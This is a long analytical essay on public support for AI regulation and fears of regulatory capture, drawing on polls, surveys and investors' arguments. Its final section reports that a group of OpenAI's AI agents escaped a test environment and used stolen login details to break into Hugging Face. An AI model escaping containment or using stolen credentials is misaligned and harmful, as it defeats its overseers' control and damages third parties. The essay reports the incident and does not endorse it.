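Some people support a rule even though most teenagers ignore it, because they think it will help later. The Star's *Australia's social media ban is floundering. Can it still help younger kids?* (2026) describes parents who expect the law to keep younger children from ever joining social media. One mother's 12-year-old son had been asking for TikTok since getting a phone the month the law took effect. Even a badly enforced law may make it easier for a parent in that position to say no.

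The government compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Koskie (2026), in *Australia's social media age restrictions have been in place for a month*, likewise argued that such laws are part of a cultural shift and don't depend on perfect enforcement. In the support model, both give a poorly enforced rule a positive value, as does someone who expects a captured rule to do some good. A 15-year-old in The Star's *'A minute to get around it'* (2026) regained access to YouTube in about a minute, but still supported the ban because of the harmful things children encounter online.

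The ban also places little burden on the adults who answer most polls, since they keep their own accounts. But more than half of the parents in the Pureprofile survey had tried to enforce the restrictions at home, and 42% of those who tried found it difficult. A rule that burdened adults more might lose support faster once it was clear that it wasn't working.

Doubting that the ban will work is also different from expecting capture. A child can get around the rule with a false birthdate even if the regulator is independent of the industry. Three months into the ban, 63% of Australians trusted their government to act in children's best interests when regulating social media, while 35% trusted the platforms to do so, according to Marketing-Interactive. The Australian results therefore show that people can support a rule they expect to fail, but they are weaker evidence about people who think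 the government is on the companies' side. The American doubters in the Pew survey are closer to that group.

Many Australians wanted stricter rules after the ban ran into problems. In YouGov polling on how to make it more effective, 58% supported stronger rules for technology companies and 56% said stricter enforcement and age checks would help. By September 2026, the government was planning a new law to give platforms a duty of care towards their users. The Point's *Australians want tougher digital duty of care laws* reported that half of Australians thought technology executives should face jail if their companies help to spread illegal and dangerous content.

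## Does distrust change what the public wants for AI regulation?

Most Americans want their government to do more to regulate AI, and most doubt that it will do this well. Polls on online privacy and on Australia's age limit for social media found the same combination. People might want even more regulation if they trusted the regulator. A few academic surveys have measured both trust in government and support for AI regulation in the same people, and distrust of government seems to make little difference to whether people want AI regulated.

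### What Americans say they want

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) answered "too little", and so did 43% of even those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive.

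The center asked again in June and July, mostly of the same people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share saying "too little" is 68%, a rise small enough to be chance. (Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points over the same months, so opinions about AI could still shift.)

People answering this question are judging the government's record, and those who distrust the government have an extra reason to judge it harshly. Some of the 68% may therefore be expressing distrust as much as a wish for more rules.

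The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on AI policy, gave people pairs of options instead. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels that anyone can sign up to, a weaker method than Annenberg's. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results, among others:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
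| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% |

The same ban won 63% against no regulation and 21% against mandatory standards. A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer but reveals little about how much they like either.

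The pairs also leave out a common alternative to safety standards, making developers pay for the harm their products cause. The full wording, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), describes "no regulation" as putting all responsibility for illegal activity on the people who use AI. It describes mandatory standards as including guardrails that prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Respondents were therefore comparing effective regulation to having no regulation, which sets the chance of capture at zero in the support model.

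The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection. In the questions on testing and reviewing models, the objections were that regulation would create red tape, slow innovation and give the government too much control over companies. These all assume that the government could constrain the companies. The questions did not raise the possibility that the companies would run the review process themselves, which voters who suspect this might have found a more persuasive objection than red tape.

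People were much less certain when a survey worded the question differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI data from a Stanford University institute, includes a 2025 survey in all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project. It asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Of those surveyed, 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far. More than a third weren't sure, compared with about 1% in the Annenberg survey.

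The question asks for a prediction, which makes it unusually relevant to regulatory capture. Someone who expects the industry to get weak rules, and objects to them, would answer "not far enough", but so would someone who expects weak rules because Congress is slow.

### Trust in the regulator

The AI Index also reports an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. An average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with the lowest share in the United States (31%) and the highest in Singapore (81%). Wording matters here too. When Pew asked Americans that spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% did and 47% didn't. More recently, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that majorities in all age groups and at all levels of education were sceptical.

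In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked people in six of the countries Ipsos surveyed how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares the two surveys.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | Average agreement that AI requires regulation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 |
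| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 |
| India | 65% | 4.77 |

Across the six countries, support is highest where trust is lowest. Six countries are too few to prove much, and they differ in many other ways, including how nervous people are about AI. The Indian figure is also doubtful, because more than half of the Indian respondents failed an attention check, and careless answers tend to pull an average towards the middle of the scale. Still, if distrust of the regulator greatly reduced support for regulation, we would not expect support in the United States and the United Kingdom to be among the highest.

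American parties show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. An Annenberg survey conducted during the same weeks found Democrats much more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little.

The obvious explanation is that a Republican was president, so Democrats both distrusted his administration and thought it was too lenient with AI companies. This kind of distrust goes with wanting stricter rules, as Daniele and colleagues suggested when they argued that people who worry most about a problem blame the government for being too lenient.

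### Seven countries, one question about support

Patterns across countries or parties may not hold among individuals, and Lundgren and Tallberg's study makes it possible to check whether they do. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 out of 7, and every country's average was above the midpoint.

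Lundgren and Tallberg then estimated how support varied with people's other answers, comparing people within the same country and adjusting for age, education, income and occupation. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference in support (7-point scale) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as a high risk, compared with a low one | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
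| Answered all three factual questions on AI correctly | +0.26 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| High trust in technology firms, compared with low | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| High trust in government, compared with low | +0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
| On the left, compared with the centre | +0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| On the right, compared with the centre | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.09 |

Among these attitudes, perceived risk had the strongest link with support, and knowledge also had a clear link. Being older, richer or better educated mattered about as much as perceived risk. Neither kind of trust nor ideology had a statistically significant link with support.

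People with low trust in government may support regulation slightly less than people with high trust, but the gap is unlikely to be more than about 0.3 points on a scale where answers typically differ from the average by about 1.6 points. People with moderate trust were, if anything, a little less supportive than people with low trust, so support doesn't rise steadily with trust.

Surprisingly, when Lundgren and Tallberg counted a score of 5 or more as support for regulation, people with high trust in technology firms had about 30% higher odds of supporting it, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people who trust the companies think that rules won't hurt them. Another possible explanation is that some people pick high numbers on every scale, which would make trust and support rise together.

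There are other reasons for caution. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this analysis, and they asked about confidence in the government in general, which is a poor guide to whether someone expects it to give in to AI companies. About four in ten respondents also failed the attention check, and random answers make any link look weaker.

### Who should write the rules

Distrust did seem to matter in the main part of the study. In this experiment, each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed for people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

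Proposals were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if they aimed at safety. They were only 2.9 points more likely to be chosen if the government developed them instead of firms, and for proposals on AI at work this made no detectable difference. Brazilians slightly preferred proposals developed by firms.

People who trusted their government more preferred government-made rules more strongly. People who trusted technology firms preferred them less strongly, though they still leaned slightly towards the government. Distrust of government may therefore affect who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules.

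This experiment also gives a rough estimate of *K*, the value people place on a captured rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave a national safety rule an average rating of about 4.75 when the government developed it and about 4.67 when technology firms did. If people really valued the two versions almost equally, expecting capture would hardly change their support.

The ratings don't show how respondents would judge a captured rule, one whose stated aim is safety but whose effect is to serve the firms. Respondents learned the aim of each proposal separately from its author, so they could take a firm-written safety rule to be a real safety rule.

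Americans are far more suspicious when a pollster asks about motives directly. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 43% think regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% think they are designed mainly to protect the public. Respondents also supported strict rules: 89% wanted companies to have to publish their safety test results, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system.

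Because 89% wanted published test results, at most 11% did not. So at least 32% of Americans both suspected the industry's drafts and wanted this rule, about three-quarters of the suspicious group. By the same arithmetic, at least 23% both suspected the drafts and supported the power to block a system, just over half of that group.

Of these polls, Verasight's comes closest to asking whether companies will control the rules. In terms of the support model, it measured what people think a captured rule would be like but didn't ask how likely they think capture is. A person can think that the industry's drafts are self-serving and still expect Congress to reject them.

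Other polls have asked related questions. The December 2025 poll for the Tech Oversight Project found that 49% of voters thought President Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies, Axios reported. The Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) reports that voters thought by two to one that his administration was too close to Big Tech companies, and by the same margin wanted states to be able to pass their own AI rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

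The Tech Oversight Project is an advocacy group with an interest in the answers, and the published results don't show whether the voters who thought Trump was too close to the companies were the same ones who wanted states to act. But the combination of views is familiar from tobacco and Australian banking, where people who thought an industry influenced one authority seemed to look for another.

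Americans' suspicion also seems to be shifting from the state to companies. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, voters rated large technology companies as a bigger threat to the country than the government, though Republicans and independents were split. This shift should increase support for regulation if Pitlik and Kouba are right that low confidence in companies affects what people want much more than low confidence in the state does.

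### Two surveys from 2023

Older research on AI gives a different impression of trust. In the American survey in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, people who trusted the government less also supported regulation less, though this result depends on what the researchers held constant.

The researchers surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. They measured support for slowing AI down with three statements, such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". They used three more to measure support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on the data centres that could train it, and on sentient AI. They measured trust in government with a single question, and also with an index that averaged the answers to that question and two others about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules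 effectively.

The table shows how support varied with trust. A value of 0.1 means that people one standard deviation higher on trust were, on average, 0.1 standard deviations higher on support.

| Measure of trust in government | Slowing AI down | Banning some AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single question, no adjustment | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Single question, adjusted for trust in companies and in AI | +0.09 | +0.09 |
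| Index, with the same adjustment | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Index, also adjusted for perceived risk | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Before any adjustment, people who distrusted the government wanted more restrictions on AI. They also tended to distrust AI companies and AI itself, and people who distrust those want restrictions. The sign flips only when we compare people who trust companies and AI equally. (The adjusted figures also allow for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, politics and familiarity with AI.)

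The adjusted figures are the better guide to the effect of distrust of government alone. But news that AI companies have captured a regulator gives people a reason to distrust both the companies and the government, and people who distrusted both wanted more regulation. The effects of the two kinds of distrust may roughly cancel out, which would fit the weak links in the seven-country study.

Adding the two questions about governments' power to the single question, to form the index, more than doubled the adjusted link with support. This suggests that people who think governments can't enforce AI rules support such rules less than their general distrust would predict. It is the closest AI polling comes to evidence that thinking regulation is futile reduces support for it.

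The link is modest, less than a third as strong as the link with perceived risk. The causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike regulation may persuade themselves that it can't work. And someone can think governments lack power over AI because the technology spreads too easily, not because industry will capture regulators.

The German government's press office commissioned the other 2023 survey, for which the polling company forsa telephoned 1,506 people in late June. One question was whether there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a model drawn as a diagram of arrows in which the probability of each answer depends directly only on the answers that point to it. They learned most of the arrows from the data but ruled some out in advance, such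 as any arrow from opinions about AI to a person's age.

In the model, 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. The strongest predictor of support was people's opinion of the European Union's planned AI law, ahead of how they intended to vote and whether they had recently seen media coverage of AI.

| View of the EU's AI rules | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 93% |
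| Appropriate | 92% |
| Don't know | 88% |
| Too strict | 73% |

Cremaschi and colleagues say that support depends on whether people think the policy is adequate. Their question asked about strictness rather than effectiveness, so someone who expects companies to ignore the EU's rules could still call them appropriate as written. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the rules, so most were giving an opinion on a law they had just learned about.

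The arrows don't show causation either. People who dislike regulation in general would call the EU's rules too strict and also reject legal requirements. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the people who thought the EU had gone too far still wanted some law. The analysis includes no measure of trust in government or companies.

### How a fatalist would answer

These surveys can't pick out capture fatalists, because other people would give the same answers for quite different reasons.

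| Question | What a capture fatalist might answer | Who else would give that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI requires regulation (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Yes | Someone who expects good regulation |
| Whether the government has done enough (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Too little | Someone who expects the next government to do more |
| Whether they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | No | Someone who thinks officials don't understand AI |
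| Whether governments have the power to regulate AI (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*) | Yes or no | Almost anyone |
| Whom industry-drafted rules benefit (Verasight) | The companies | Someone who expects Congress to reject the drafts |

The fourth row is the most awkward because some fatalists would say governments have the power to regulate AI but will never use it against the companies, while others would say the companies have already taken that power away.

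Surveys about losing control of AI come close to measuring whether people think anyone can still steer it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it grows more powerful and that Congress should make sure the risk is addressed. The item combines two statements, and agreeing with both doesn't show whether a person thinks Congress could succeed. The poll also found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. A person who thinks the companies will build it regardless can agree with that too.

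The German survey has a blunter item, "I fear AI will become uncontrollable". About 40% strongly agreed and another 30% somewhat agreed. Among those who strongly agreed, 48% thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed. So people with this fear tended to want stricter rules, and few seem to have concluded that rules were pointless. But the item measures fear, whereas a fatalist is certain of the outcome. A better question would ask whether people still have time to decide how companies develop AI, or whether that has already been settled.

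### Why high support can hide an effect

Because so many people support AI regulation, even a survey that identified fatalists perfectly might find about as much support among them as among everyone else. Suppose that opinions on AI regulation follow a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point on it tells pollsters they support regulation. Suppose also that becoming a fatalist moves a person down the curve by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest change. In a country where half of people support regulation, support among fatalists would be 38%, a gap of 12 points. In a country where 90% support it, support among fatalists would be 84%, a gap of only 6 points, even though fatalists' opinions had shifted by the same amount.

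If 12% of people were fatalists, about the share of Canadians who call themselves climate doomers, national support would fall from 90% to just over 89%. A poll of 1,000 people would include about 120 fatalists, and the margin of error on the difference between them and everyone else would be about 7 points, so the poll would miss the effect more often than not. It would probably miss the opposite effect too, because if anger at the companies moved people up the curve by the same amount, support among the angry would rise only from 90% to 94%.

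Something like this seems to have happened in the German data. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was by far the strongest predictor of how people judged the strictness of the EU's rules, but it had almost no link with whether they wanted legal requirements at all. Some people called the rules appropriate and others called them too weak, but nearly everyone in both groups wanted legal requirements, so that question couldn't measure how much more regulation the second group wanted.

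Responses in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey are less concentrated at the top of the scale. The average of 5.28 out of 7 leaves plenty of room for people to be less supportive, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the weak link with trust. But the question was whether AI requires regulation at all, and a person can strongly agree that it does without caring much about the issue.

Questions that divide people more evenly would be better for detecting an effect. For example, the AI Policy Institute asked whether government experts should test the most advanced models before release. Respondents read that supporters think testing would catch serious risks, and that critics think it could slow down American AI and give the government too much influence over private companies. After reading both arguments, 59% were in favour and 23% were against. A pollster could repeat this question but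 replace the critics' argument for half of the respondents, telling them that critics expect the companies to end up controlling the tests. Comparing the two halves would show whether that argument reduces support more than the original one.

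## How do technologists' beliefs about capture affect the AI debate?

Since 2023, some of the best-known technology investors have argued that the leading AI companies would end up controlling any rules meant for them, and that lawmakers should therefore pass fewer rules on developing AI. Many critics of the same companies also expect capture, but conclude that the rules should be stricter and the regulators more independent.

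It is easy to find out what each side says, but much harder to find out how many people it has persuaded. A few investors and officials are a poor sample of the thousands of engineers and researchers who build AI, so their cases are only anecdotal evidence of what technologists in general believe.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the usual arguments against reform into three kinds, in a passage that Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces. The futility argument holds that a reform will fail to "make a dent" in the problem, the perversity argument that it will make the problem worse, and the jeopardy argument that it isn't worth doing because it endangers something society has already achieved. The New York Review of Books summarises the book as saying that people raise these objections against any reform,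 and that the objections are often wrong.

Belief in capture can support the futility argument if people expect companies to make an AI law ineffective. It can also support the perversity argument if they expect companies to turn the law into a barrier against smaller rivals, at least when the law was meant to restrain powerful companies. The jeopardy argument doesn't depend on capture, because even a sound rule might slow useful inventions.

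The difference matters in the support model, where a sound rule is worth 100 and regulating costs 10. The table shows how likely a person must think capture is before they stop supporting regulation under each argument.

| Argument | Claim about an AI rule | Change in the model | Chance of capture that ends support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futility | Companies will make it toothless | A captured rule is worth 0 | 0.90 |
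| Perversity | Companies will use it to shut out rivals | A captured rule is worth −80 | 0.50 |
| Futility and jeopardy together | Companies will make it toothless, and even a sound rule would slow innovation | A captured rule is worth 0 and regulating costs 40 | 0.60 |

Investors in AI have mostly used the perversity argument, which can persuade someone who thinks capture is as likely as not. The futility argument alone persuades only people who are nearly certain of capture.

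### "The friend of the incumbent"

Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark and an investor in Uber, spoke about capture at a conference in Los Angeles in September 2023. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he quoted Stigler and had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!"

Gurley's main example was Tropos Networks, a start-up that Benchmark had backed. Its wireless technology could provide free Wi-Fi across a city centre, and hundreds of mayors were interested. Lobbyists for Verizon and Comcast then got the Pennsylvania legislature to pass bills protecting the companies from such challengers, and similar laws spread to other states. The story shows that companies can get laws that keep rivals out, but it is weak evidence that a law meant to protect the public would turn into a barrier, because by Gurley's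 account the companies wanted these laws from the start. These bills were more like the pre-emption laws that tobacco companies promoted to keep city councils from acting.

Gurley then turned to AI and showed a headline about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urging the Senate to regulate the industry. He accused the leading companies of talking down open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because those models were their biggest threat. Some evidence supported his suspicion. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that open-sourcing very powerful AI would be unwise, but that competition was at that point a more salient reason for secrecy than safety. But Altman had told lawmakers that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source efforts, though they would still have to comply with some rules.

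Gurley did think capture could be limited, however. In the discussion afterwards, he called for "massive transparency" about money in politics, with every donation made public as soon as it arrives. That would be pointless if nothing could limit capture. The talk's closing line, that Silicon Valley owes its success to being so far from Washington, got great applause. The entrepreneur Steve Blank wrote in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023) that it was bad advice for start-ups entering regulated markets.

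### Baptists and Bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a bleaker argument that June in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed an idea that economists have drawn from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and "Bootleggers" made fortunes selling it illegally once the ban removed their legal competition. In his analogy, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear disaster, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source models. According to Fortune (2023), he said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which nobody could build AI without fleets of lawyers.

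The essay then comes close to capture fatalism. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," Andreessen wrote, and this holds even when the Baptists are right about the danger. If so, showing that AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough to justify regulating it. But Andreessen also thinks the main danger is imaginary, and most of the essay disputes the risks themselves. In the support model, a person with that view sees little value in even a sound rule and would oppose it whether or not they expected capture. The capture argument is aimed at readers who do think AI is dangerous.

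Andreessen's evidence is the Dodd–Frank Act. He says reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), an essay published by Andreessen's firm, adds that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since the law passed. Both points fit the theory of capture, but small American banks had been closing and merging for decades before the law passed in 2010. The law also had other aims, so the size of the banks is an incomplete test of it.

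Judging arguments by who gains from them also casts doubt on arguments against regulation. Andreessen suggested that people whose universities or charities pay them to warn about AI are probably Bootleggers too. In marginal notes on his essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objected that one of its supporting links leads to a Stanford project that found many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. By Andreessen's standard, he would also be a Bootlegger, because he is a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups and stands to profit if no rule holds them back.

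Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture on these grounds, including Andreessen's. One of the experts they interviewed also pointed to Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would fund candidates who shared its views and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". The expert said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The firm was therefore warning that money would corrupt regulation while offering money to politicians who opposed regulation. Andreessen could still be right about the banks, even though he has a stake in the answer.

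A better test of how much the belief in capture influences a person's view of AI regulation is whether they apply it consistently. McCune accepts that AI needs some new rules, as long as they cover its use and not its development. If companies always captured regulators, they would capture the regulators of AI use too. McCune could reply that rules on use don't require a start-up to hire lawyers before it has a product, so they do little to keep out competitors. That is a reasonable reply, but the argument is then about the cost of particular rules, which lawmakers can change.

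### When a company asks for rules

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

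Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media reported that the essay described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they build and to listen to people's concerns.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the charge and pointed to common ground with Vice President JD Vance, according to Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Hoffman, who defended the company, is also a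 venture capitalist, and in 2023 he and Andreessen both signed a statement supporting Meta's open model Llama 2. Investors in AI evidently don't all agree about which companies are trying to capture regulators.

Sacks claimed that Anthropic was spreading fear as a tactic and that the rules it wanted would benefit it at the expense of start-ups. Anthropic's agreement with the administration on other matters doesn't answer either claim. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's fear is sincere, but they can check who has to comply with a law. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Such a law is poorly suited to crushing start-ups, though it could still help one large company against another.

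The division into Baptists and Bootleggers makes it easy to forget that a company can sincerely believe in a rule that benefits it. Gurley treated Altman's call for regulation as evidence of a plan to shut out rivals, and Sacks treated Anthropic's warnings the same way. Critics of industry, meanwhile, see lobbying against rules as evidence of capture. If people read both support and opposition as signs of capture, a company has less reason to back even a rule it thinks is good. Belief in capture might therefore make an AI law less likely to pass without changing what the public wants. This is a guess about how companies might react, and the disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic don't establish it.

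### Do AI rules favour large firms?

The economic part of the investors' case is sound. Suppose that documenting a model's safety costs $2 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $10 million. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed, a former congressional staffer, thought that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them nothing and force competitors to catch up.

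Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but exemptions are hard to draft. McCune complains that California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was supposed to cover only the largest models, but that some versions would have affected research labs and hobbyists. Exempting too many firms is also risky, as Silicon Valley Bank's collapse after the 2018 exemptions suggests.

Other experts doubted that AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using policy this way. An economist at a think tank said the idea made no sense because training a leading model costs a billion dollars, which already keeps most rivals out. Another interviewee thought AI companies weren't trying to do this because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That was in early 2024, and the largest developers have since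 done so.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because of the risk of capture, yet describes technology companies as having been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It presents capture by groups whose income AI threatens as the greater concern. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies might all press a regulator to restrict AI. An association of lawyers, for instance, could ask for a rule against AI legal advice and present it as a safety measure.

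Even if the investors are wrong about the companies' motives, their argument could influence the public. Americans' support for climate rules dropped when they read that the rules would hurt small firms and spare large ones, and the claim that AI rules create a cartel is much the same.

McCune also argues that much of the push for AI regulation comes from well-funded advocacy groups rather than ordinary Americans. This is wrong about stated support, since most Americans tell pollsters that the government has done too little. It may be closer to the truth about active demand, but a shortage of public campaigners wouldn't mean the public is indifferent.

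### The same belief, used to demand stronger rules

Most of the policy experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that companies would get weak rules or none. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, and the influence they described has little to do with licences and cartels. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss. For example, companies argue that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. They also move the discussion into technical detail, where they know much more than anybody else. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military using the military's own statistics.

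Experts in 13 interviews pointed to direct lobbying. One noted that in 2023, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. In ten interviews, experts discussed influence over academics, who often depend on companies for the computing power they need for research. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft, which became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI.

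Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This is evidence against the theory that they want regulation to keep out rivals, because a company with that aim would lobby for strict rules in private too. The behavior is better explained by companies wanting to look responsible while keeping the rules weak. According to one congressional staffer, trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI.

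Wei and colleagues propose remedies that all assume people can limit capture. They want governments and civil society to build their own technical expertise, with independent funding so that researchers don't rely on the companies. They also recommend stricter ethics and transparency requirements for officials, and easier access to policymakers for groups outside the industry. They caution against declaring AI policy captured while lawmakers are still debating it, because a premature accusation can confuse people or backfire.

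Birhane and colleagues, who call capture an emergency, found that the arguments used most often to justify industry influence were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it is against the national interest. McCune's essay relies on the first and third. To Birhane and colleagues, then, arguments like those of Andreessen's firm are part of how capture works, while Andreessen thinks the same of warnings about AI risk. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares AI companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Campaigners can take some encouragement from the tobacco comparison, because most countries passed strict tobacco laws despite the industry's opposition.

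The two sides mostly disagree about what capture produces and whether anyone can prevent it. If it produces barriers that help the largest companies, it makes sense to have fewer rules, but if it produces weak rules, it makes sense to strengthen them and protect the people who write them. There are also positions in between. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, but does not reject regulation altogether. Hirschman, quoted on the page for *The Rhetoric of Reaction* on Kris Yotam's wiki, advised weighing the risks of acting and of not acting, and remembering that the worst is not certain to happen. Andreessen's essay, by contrast, treats the worst outcome of regulating as nearly certain.

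### Three dismissals at OpenAI

People inside AI companies know what the companies are doing, so they can influence regulation in a way that the public can't. Belief in capture or fear of losing their jobs might discourage them from speaking up. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 illustrates both possibilities.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

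OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

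Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up.

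Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. The dismissals could discourage staff from speaking out even if the three did break the company's rules, because colleagues who don't know which rules they broke can't be sure what is safe to say. OpenAI may have good reasons for not explaining further, such as privacy or the threat of a lawsuit.

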